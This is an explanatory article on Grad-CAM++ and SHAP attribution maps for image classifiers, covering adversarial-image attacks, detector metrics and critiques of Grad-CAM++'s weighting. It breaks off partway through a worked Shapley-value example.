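# Grad-CAM++ and SHAP explanations of image classifiers, and their use in detecting adversarial images

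## Classifiers, attribution maps and adversarial images

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class, such as "panda" or "toaster", from a fixed list. A common design is the convolutional neural network, which learns millions of weights from labelled photographs. Those weights alone do not show why a particular image received its label. Grad-CAM++ and SHAP try to explain this by scoring how much each region or pixel of the image contributes to the classifier's output. Grad-CAM++ (an extension of "gradient-weighted class activation mapping") uses activity inside the network, while SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

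An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered to make a classifier give the wrong label. The attacker can compute a change too slight for a person to notice. Several research groups have tried to detect these images using explanations of the classifier's output.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat a grey image of *h* by *w* pixels as a vector of *hw* intensities between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector of 3*hw* intensities, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers.

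The first convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixel values beneath it, and a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative sums with zero. Each filter's output is a feature map, a grid of activations that are large where the local pattern fits the filter. Later layers apply their own filters to the stack of feature maps, and pooling steps shrink the grids, often by keeping only the largest value in each small block. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a technique for finding which input patterns activate a given feature map. By the last convolutional layer, the grid may measure only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, but each cell still corresponds roughly to an area of the image.

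That correspondence usually ends in the layers that follow, which combine values from the whole grid. The network used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) is typical of its period. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by fully connected layers, the last two with 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. The 4,096 outputs of the penultimate layer are a compressed description of the whole image. The final layer uses them to compute 1,000 logits, one raw score for each class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate values plus a constant.

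Softmax then converts the logits $Z_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{Z_c}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes, and the photograph gets logits of 4 for panda, 2 for bear and 1 for gibbon. The probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the classifier predicts "panda". If the bear logit falls to 0, the probability of panda rises to 93.6%, although the panda logit is unchanged. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, since an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the logits of the other classes. The choice between logits and probabilities also matters for explanations, because a map that explains the panda probability may highlight pixels that only lower the bear logit.

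### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a class score is a list of rates of change, one for each input number. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would move if that number rose by a tiny amount and all the others stayed put. Simonyan and colleagues express this as a linear approximation of the class score $S_c$ near a particular image $I_0$:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

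In a linear classifier, *w* would be the weights themselves and would be the same for every image. In a deep network, the approximation holds only close to $I_0$, and *w* varies from image to image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 entries of *w* in one backward pass.

The same procedure can compute the gradients used by both Grad-CAM++ and most standard attacks. Grad-CAM++ uses the gradient of a logit with respect to a feature map inside the network, while the attacks use the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training is meant to minimize) with respect to the pixels.

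### Three questions an attribution map might answer

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution method as one that returns, for a chosen class, a contribution score for every input feature. These scores, arranged in the shape of the image, form an attribution map. The definition leaves "contribution" undefined, and defining it is hard. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a map has one unknown score per feature but the scores have to fit only one prediction, so infinitely many maps would work. They add that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition. People use attribution maps to answer at least three questions.

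An attribution map is meant to show where in an image the evidence for a class lies. Simonyan and colleagues call this the "spatial support" of the class, and tested their gradient maps by using them to locate objects. On a 2013 benchmark, their procedure had a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which had been trained to locate objects. This was respectable for a network trained only on labels, but locating an object is not quite the same as locating the evidence for its class. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that covered only the animal would have looked right to a person but misrepresented what that classifier used.

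**Sensitivity** is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and the gradient measures it directly. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish what makes an image more or less a car, which sensitivity measures, from what makes it a car.

Some attribution methods, including SHAP, estimate how much of the class score each pixel accounts for. They need a baseline, which is a reference input that represents the pixel's absence. A black image is a common choice. Many of these methods satisfy completeness, which means that the scores in the map add up to the class score for the image minus the class score for the baseline. Grad-CAM++ is closer to methods that show where in the image the evidence for a class is, although it uses gradients to weight its feature maps.

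Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, and both rankings can be correct, as a small example from Ancona and colleagues shows. A linear model predicts capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The model is more sensitive to the second investment, whose coefficient is 10, than to the first, whose coefficient is 1.05. But if someone puts 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the first contributes 10,500 to the result and the second only 1,000, measured against a baseline of zero.

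Deep networks add a further difficulty because their responses flatten out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. The gradient is zero on the level part, so a sensitivity map there attributes nothing to the input, even though the input produced the entire rise. In a classifier, a pixel could therefore be decisive for "panda" and still have a gradient near zero, because much other evidence also supports the panda logit.

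*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map with one score per input can satisfy both completeness and even a weak requirement of local sensitivity. A linear model of *D* inputs has *D* weights and a constant, or *D* + 1 numbers, but the map has only *D* scores. Anyone comparing two attribution methods therefore has to check first that both are meant to measure the same thing.

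A seemingly more direct method is to hide part of the image and measure the drop in the score. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares and found that the map depended on the size of the squares, focusing on the main subject only when they were large. Wang and colleagues note that the covering itself disturbs the classifier. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the drop comes from losing useful evidence and how much comes from adding an odd grey patch.

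### What counts as an adversarial image

Let *F(x)* be the label that the classifier gives to an image *x*, and suppose the label is correct. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, give the usual formal definition, which in slightly adapted notation calls $x' = x + \delta$ adversarial if

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon.$$

The perturbation δ is the alteration, and ε is the limit on its size. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The subscript *p* says how to measure size, and Carlini and Wagner describe the three measures in common use:

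- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however large the changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images as vectors.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values changed.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms constrain an attacker in different ways. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 values of a colour photograph by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the L-infinity size is about 0.004, the L2 size about 1.5 and the L0 size 50,176 pixels. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L-infinity size of 1, an L2 size of about 1.7 and an L0 size of 1. The two changes are almost equal in L2 size but differ greatly in the other two. All three norms approximate what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that none is a perfect measure of it.

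Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the way they add up across many inputs. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the output by ε*mn*. With ε at 1/255, weights of size 0.01 and 150,528 inputs, the shift is about 5.9. In the earlier example, this would raise the "gibbon" logit from 1 to about 6.9, well above the "panda" logit of 4. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the logit by only about 0.015. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Their best-known demonstration, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, changes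 a network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon" with a change no one can see.

Three attacks recur in tests of defences and detectors:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε on every input value in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps from a random start and after each one brings the image back within the limit.
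- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising a distance term together with a term on the logits, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes it.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as still the standard benchmark for defences. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network to resist attack, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried. A high detection rate against FGSM alone is likewise weak evidence that a detector will work against stronger attacks.

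The classifier's confidence also gives little warning. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a network for handwritten digits, with a fairly large ε of 0.25. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) describe an attack that can change the image visibly and without restriction, but only within a small area. They optimised a sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that an attacker can print it and place it in a scene without knowing what else the scene contains. A classifier that had labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay on the table. A good attribution map of the "toaster" score should highlight the sticker. A perturbation spread thinly over the whole image has no single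 location to highlight, so success in finding patches is weak evidence of success with FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner images.

### How to score a detector

A detector labels an image as ordinary or adversarial. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it flags.

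Suppose four ordinary images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial images score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four adversarial images and wrongly flags one ordinary image, for a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four adversarial images but raises the false-positive rate to 50%. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates false positives but misses half of the adversarial images.

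AUC (often written ROC-AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The eight images form 16 such pairs, and the adversarial image scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Because AUC averages over all thresholds, a detector with a good AUC can still have a poor true-positive rate at the low false-positive rates that a working system would need.

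### Why explanations might give an attack away

The altered panda looks like the original, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". Some of the values computed between the pixels and the logits have changed, so an attribution map for the gibbon score may not resemble the maps for real photographs of gibbons. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) set out to build a detector on this idea. Bhusal and colleagues later pursued it too, and report that the attributions of adversarial images differ markedly from those of ordinary images even though the perturbations are small. They used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the image.

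A visible difference between the attribution maps of an original image and its adversarial copy is not enough to detect attacks, though it is reasonable to hope that the maps can help. The map for "gibbon" will usually differ from the map for "panda" even on the unaltered photograph, because it explains a different class. A detector in use also has no original for comparison. It has to determine whether a single map is unusual, when the maps of ordinary images already vary widely and the classifier sometimes gets those images wrong too. An attacker who knows about the detector can also compute the map and look for a perturbation that changes the label while leaving the map looking normal.

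## How Grad-CAM++ produces a heatmap

Grad-CAM++ builds a heatmap from the feature maps of one convolutional layer, normally the last. It gives each feature map a weight for the class being explained, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Two older methods, class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM, follow almost the same steps but use different weights, so any advantage of Grad-CAM++ over them has to come from its weights.

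### From CAM to Grad-CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced CAM for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network reduces each feature map to a single number by averaging its cells (global average pooling), and a final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these numbers. Let $A_{ij}^k$ be the activation of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight that links feature map *k* to class *c*. Apart from constants, the class score is

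$$Y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}^k.$$

The order of the sums makes no difference, so the score is also the total, over all cells, of

$$L_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k.$$

These values form the CAM heatmap. They add up to the class score, so the heatmap divides the score exactly among the layer's cells. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) point out two drawbacks of CAM: it works only for networks with the pooling layer, and it involves training a new linear classifier for each class.

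*Grad-CAM* (2016) removed this restriction by taking the weights from gradients. For a layer with *Z* cells, the weight of a feature map is the average gradient of the class score over those cells:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

In a CAM-type network, the gradient at every cell of feature map *k* is $w_k^c$, so the average is also $w_k^c$ and Grad-CAM reproduces CAM. In other networks, the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging it into one number per feature map loses that variation.

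Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU:

$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big).$$

Suppose three feature maps have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. A cell with activations of 2, 1 and 0 gets a value of 1.2. A cell with activations of 0, 1 and 3 gets −1.0, which the ReLU turns into 0. The heatmap therefore shows only net evidence for the class, and a region with strong evidence against the class looks the same as one with no activation.

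Finally, the software usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and stretches the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel from the nearest cells. After rescaling, the hottest cell has a value of 1 whether the logit was 5 or 25. In most networks, the values also don't add up to the class score, because of the averaging and the ReLU. A Grad-CAM heatmap ranks regions within one image, but its brightness is a poor measure of how much evidence one image holds compared with another.

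### New weights for small regions

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's heatmap often misses some objects when an image contains several of the same class, such as three dogs, and often covers only part of the object when there is just one. They attribute both faults to Grad-CAM's use of a plain average of the gradients. Their example is a layer of 80 cells and three feature maps, each of which responds to a different part of the object. The feature maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. Activations and gradients are both 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere.

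Grad-CAM gives these feature maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Every active cell matters equally to the class score, yet in the heatmap the smallest region is less than a seventh as bright as the largest.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum over positive gradients:

$$w_k^c = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right).$$

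The ReLU discards cells where more activation would lower the class score. The coefficient α sets how much each remaining cell counts. In the example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set α to 1 divided by the sum of the gradients in the feature map. This makes α 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 for the three maps. Each map's weight is then 1, so the three regions are equally bright.

For real networks they derive a different formula. They put the new weights into CAM's equation for the class score, differentiate both sides twice with respect to a single activation and solve for α:

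$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k\, \dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}.$$

Second and third derivatives are awkward to compute, so they define the class score as the exponential of the logit, $Y^c = e^{S^c}$. If the layers between the feature maps and the logit contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, the second derivative of the logit itself is zero. The higher derivatives of the exponential then reduce to powers of the ordinary gradient. With $g_{ij}^k = \partial S^c / \partial A_{ij}^k$, the formula becomes

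$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{(g_{ij}^k)^2}{2\,(g_{ij}^k)^2 + (g_{ij}^k)^3 \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}.$$

With this closed form, Grad-CAM++ needs only slightly more computation than Grad-CAM. A forward pass gives the feature maps and the logit, and one backward pass gives the gradients. The program computes α from the gradients and the total activation of each feature map, sums the positive gradients weighted by α, and then follows the same remaining steps as Grad-CAM.

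However, the closed form does not give the equal weights in the example. With gradients of 1, α is 1/(2 + 15) in the largest region, 1/(2 + 4) in the middle one and 1/(2 + 2) in the smallest, so the weights are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not make this calculation.

| Method | Weights | Brightness relative to the largest region |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15/80, 4/80, 2/80 | 1, 0.27, 0.13 |
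| Grad-CAM++ as the example intends | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ closed form, gradients of 1 | 15/17, 4/6, 2/4 | 1, 0.76, 0.57 |

The closed form removes much, but not all, of the imbalance in this example. In a real network, the amount it removes depends on the size of the gradients.

### The resolution of the heatmap

With a last layer of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, the heatmap of a 224 by 224 image contains only 49 or 196 separate values for 50,176 pixels. Each cell covers a tile of 32 by 32 pixels on the smaller grid and 16 by 16 on the larger one. Enlarging the grid gives every pixel a value, but most of these values are interpolated between neighbouring cells. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that enlarging adds artefacts and hides fine detail. A cell's activation also depends on pixels outside its tile, because each convolution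 draws on neighbouring positions.

A Grad-CAM++ heatmap usually cannot support a claim such as "the classifier relied on the dog's left eye." For adversarial images, the heatmap may show that the evidence for the predicted class has moved to another region, but it cannot identify the individual pixels an attacker changed.

Guided Grad-CAM++ produces a much sharper picture than the heatmap alone. It multiplies the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that drops negative values as it carries gradients back to the pixels. All the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. The heatmap only dims areas with low scores, so the sharper picture is no better evidence that Grad-CAM++ has found the right pixels.

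Another option is to use an earlier layer, whose grid may have 56 by 56 cells. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and their heatmaps tend to be noisy and less specific to the class. LayerCAM, a related method, works better on these layers because it weights each cell separately. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) says that LayerCAM uses the positive gradient at each location and can combine the detail of early layers with the class evidence of later ones. In the example with 80 cells, each active cell's weight would be its own gradient of 1, so LayerCAM would make all three regions equally bright without α.

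### The 2017 evaluation

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ mainly on VGG-16, a convolutional network, and repeated the main tests on the older AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50. They multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens the areas with low scores, and passed the result to the network. If the high-scoring areas contain the features the network uses to classify the image, its confidence in its original class should fall only a little.

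The comparison of Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM used three measures. Average drop is the mean percentage fall in confidence from the original image to the darkened one, with any rise counted as zero, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%. Increase in confidence is the share of images for which the darkened version scored higher than the original. Win rate is the share of images on which a method had the smaller fall. The images came from the validation sets of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller collection. In the table, the Grad-CAM++ figure comes before the Grad-CAM figure.

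| Images and network | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Increase in confidence, % (higher is better) | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 36.84 / 46.56 | 17.05 / 13.42 | 70.72 / 29.28 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 62.75 / 82.86 | 8.24 / 3.16 | 86.56 / 13.44 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28.90 / 30.36 | 22.16 / 22.11 | 60.51 / 39.49 |
| VOC 2007, VGG-16 | 19.53 / 28.54 | 18.96 / 21.43 | 61.47 / 39.44 |
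| VOC 2007, AlexNet | 29.16 / 45.82 | 19.76 / 14.38 | 72.79 / 27.21 |
| VOC 2007, ResNet-50 | 16.19 / 20.86 | 19.52 / 21.99 | 58.61 / 41.39 |

Grad-CAM++ had the lower average drop in all six comparisons, but the margin on ImageNet shrank from 20 percentage points with AlexNet to 1.5 with ResNet-50. On VOC 2007, Grad-CAM increased the network's confidence more often with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. (The published win rates for VGG-16 on VOC 2007 add up to slightly more than 100%.)

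A localisation test compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn boxes around objects in PASCAL VOC 2012. The score is the highlighted area inside the box divided by the combined area of the box and any highlighting outside it. When every non-zero pixel counted as highlighted, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.34 and Grad-CAM scored 0.33. The scores were 0.38 and 0.28 with a brightness threshold of 0.25, and 0.28 and 0.16 with a threshold of 0.5. Much of the advantage of Grad-CAM++ therefore comes from its brighter heatmaps, because more of their area passes a given threshold. With the best of the three thresholds for each method, the scores are 0.38 and 0.33.

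Chattopadhyay and colleagues also showed 250 ImageNet images to 13 people with no background in deep learning. For each image, participants saw one heatmap-masked picture from each method, unlabelled, and chose the one that better described the object or marked the two as the same. Each image was worth one point, split according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and "same" received 84.23. Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the network. But the participants knew the correct class and judged how well the picture showed the object, so a heatmap that revealed a classifier's reliance on snow behind a husky would probably have lost. The images also came from the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best, so we learn little from the study about heatmaps for mistaken predictions, which are the ones that matter for adversarial images.

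### What the masking tests measure

A low average drop shows that the visible parts of the image are enough for the network to keep its prediction, but not that the heatmap left out what the network did not need. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this weakness with Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method. Its map is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top-left corner, so the masked image is nearly identical to the original. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% and increased confidence on 45.51% of images, while Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 32.88% and increased confidence on 20.10%.

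This matters for the 2017 results because Grad-CAM++ tends to highlight more of the image. Poppi and colleagues measured the overall brightness of the maps on a scale where Fake-CAM gets 100. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ scored 43.99 and Grad-CAM 22.24. Some of Grad-CAM++'s smaller drop must come from leaving more of the image visible.

Size is only part of the explanation, because Grad-CAM++ also seems to rank regions better than the original Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the two methods while keeping the same share of pixels for both, and Grad-CAM++ preserved at least as much confidence at every share they tried. Poppi and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels in order of their scores and track the class probability, so the heatmap's overall brightness doesn't affect the result. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM in both tests on all six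 networks they tried, using the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images. Its insertion score was 36.60 against 19.56 with VGG-16, and 53.51 against 48.48 with ResNet-50.

The size of Grad-CAM++'s lead over Grad-CAM is much less certain. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported average drops of 28.90% for Grad-CAM++ and 30.36% for Grad-CAM, while Poppi and colleagues reported 12.82% and 32.99%. Both used nominally the same network design, images and metric, so implementation details must matter a lot. In all of these tests, as with the grey squares described earlier, masking can itself disturb the classifier.

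Domeniconi and colleagues tested the metrics on images where they knew which region determined the class. They placed coloured circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, so that only the shape could reveal the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then measured how closely each metric tracked the overlap between an attribution map and the true shape. Average drop had the weakest correlation of all the metrics, both on these images and on a second artificial dataset. It is still common. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists it among the standard measures, and *Fusion-CAM* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with Grad-CAM++ and others.

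### The critique of the weights

The better ranking could come from α or just from dropping negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas (2022) argue in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients* that it comes from dropping negative gradients, and they also find errors in the derivation of α.

The derivation starts from an equation that cannot determine the weights α. Each class has one equation but a separate unknown for every cell of every feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, which makes 100,352 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of values fit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues get a single answer by treating α as a constant when they differentiate, although the α they derive depends on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when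 the answer is $\alpha = x$. They show that the published derivative would be wrong even if α were constant, because it omits a sum over feature maps and the mixed second derivatives.

The exponential adds an arbitrary choice. The function $e^{\lambda S^c}$ is just as smooth for any positive λ, but it changes the formula:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\, g_{ij}^k \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}.$$

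λ controls how much the method evens out the regions, but the derivation gives no reason to set it to 1. In the example with gradients of 1, setting λ to 10 would bring the three weights within 8% of one another, while a λ close to zero would return them to a ratio of about 15:4:2.

Lerma and Lucas found that α clusters around 1/2 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. This is more serious than the faulty derivation, since a faulty derivation can still lead to a useful formula. For one sample image, the term added to 2 in the denominator mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and α ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. They found the same clustering across 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. If α is 1/2 everywhere, the weight of a feature map is half the sum of its positive gradients. Rescaling the heatmap removes the constant factor, and the result is Grad-CAM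 with negative gradients set to zero, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM+. Some software already uses this variant under the name Grad-CAM.

When α is near 1/2, the imbalance that Grad-CAM++ was meant to remove comes back. Halving 15, 4 and 2 leaves them in the same 15:4:2 proportions that Grad-CAM gave. The improvement in the earlier table relied on gradients of 1, which made the added term as large as 15. With gradients of 0.01, the added terms fall to 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02, which are within or close to the range for VGG-16. The closed form then gives weights in the proportions 14.1:4.0:2, so the small regions are almost as faint as they were with Grad-CAM.

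Lerma and Lucas also found that the formula is numerically unstable. When the added term is close to −2, the denominator is close to zero and α can become arbitrarily large, positive or negative. On the ImageNetV2 images, α ranged from about −1.4 million to 559,000. This does less damage in most convolutional networks because their feature maps are taken after a ReLU and contain no negative activations. Without negative activations, α can exceed 1/2 or turn negative only where the gradient is negative, and the weight formula multiplies those cells by zero. In networks where activations can be negative, the extreme values can reach the heatmap.

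To compare two methods directly, Lerma and Lucas fed masked images to the network and took the ratio of the class probabilities that the two methods preserved. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios over 4,219 ImageNetV2 images for which the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. A ratio above 1 favours the method named first.

| Comparison | Gradients of the logit | Gradients of the probability |
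|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Dropping negative gradients accounts for most of the gain over Grad-CAM: on a logarithmic scale, about 70% with logits and about 90% with probabilities. Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ are less interchangeable on single images than on average. One standard deviation of the ratio between them corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 with gradients of the logit and 1.1 with gradients of the probability. The two methods can therefore fairly be called "equivalent" on average, but the word is too strong for every heatmap. The test also has the weaknesses of masking and covers only one dataset. Lerma and Lucas call for comparisons on other networks.

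They also cite an experiment from the original paper, in which Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the negative gradients on VOC 2007. The average drop rose from 19.53% to 32.43%, worse than Grad-CAM's 28.54%. This fits the claim that Grad-CAM++ improves on Grad-CAM because it uses only the positive gradients, but it is weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because keeping the negative gradients also includes the cells where α is unstable.

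Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In practice, a finding about Grad-CAM++ on a standard convolutional network probably also applies to Grad-CAM with positive gradients.

### Later comparisons and vision transformers

Grad-CAM++ is now more a standard baseline than a leading method. Eshghi and colleagues, who reviewed 57 papers on CAM-type methods in August 2026, say it covers multiple objects better but still depends on gradients, which can be noisy or vanish when the score has levelled off. Score-CAM avoids gradients by masking the image with each feature map and using the resulting class score as that map's weight. In tests by Poppi and colleagues, it beat Grad-CAM++ on insertion for all six networks, but it needs a separate forward pass for each feature map, and there may be hundreds of them.

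Domeniconi and colleagues included two newer networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny (a convolutional network) and Swin-Tiny (a vision transformer). They scored heatmaps for 1,000 ImageNet images with their own metric, ARCC, where higher scores are better. ARCC combines a test that perturbs the most and least important pixels, a penalty for highlighting too much, and a check that the heatmap stays similar when the method runs again on the masked image. They also tested a refinement, RefineCAM, that multiplies the heatmap from an early layer by those from all the later layers.

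| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM++ with RefineCAM | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Without the refinement, Grad-CAM++ scored lower than LayerCAM on all four networks. Its lowest score was on the transformer, where the refinement made it worse. These figures come from the shallowest stage of each network, where heatmaps are noisiest, so they do not show how Grad-CAM++ performs at the last layer, where it is usually applied. The scores also varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.32 for unrefined Grad-CAM++.

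Transformers give more basic reasons for caution. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Software can arrange the tokens in a grid and treat them as feature maps, but attention layers mix information between distant tokens, so a hot cell may hold evidence from another part of the image. The closed form for α also assumes that only weighted sums and ReLUs lie between the chosen layer and the logit, and attention layers break that assumption. Eshghi and colleagues describe methods designed for transformers, which trace relevance back from the class score through the attention layers and the connections that bypass them.

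## How SHAP divides a class score among parts of an image

SHAP compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on versions of the image with parts removed. It credits each part with the difference that part makes to the output, averaged over many combinations of the other parts. The averaging rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Grad-CAM++, by contrast, uses only the activations and gradients from the intact image.

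### The Shapley value

SHAP treats *n* parts of an image, either single pixels or larger regions, as players. A coalition *S* is the set of parts that remain visible, and *v(S)* is the classifier's score for a chosen class when the other parts are masked. In *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), *v(S)* is the class's logit, and a fixed baseline fills the hidden pixels. The class stays the same for every coalition, even when the classifier would give the masked image a different label.

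With *N* as the set of all parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of part *i*, which is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in *S* come before *i* when all the parts are added in random order.

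Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C. The class score is 0.1 when none is visible. It is 0.5 for A alone, 0.3 for B alone and 0.1 for C alone. The pairs AB, AC and BC score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the whole image scores 0.9. The regions can join in six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
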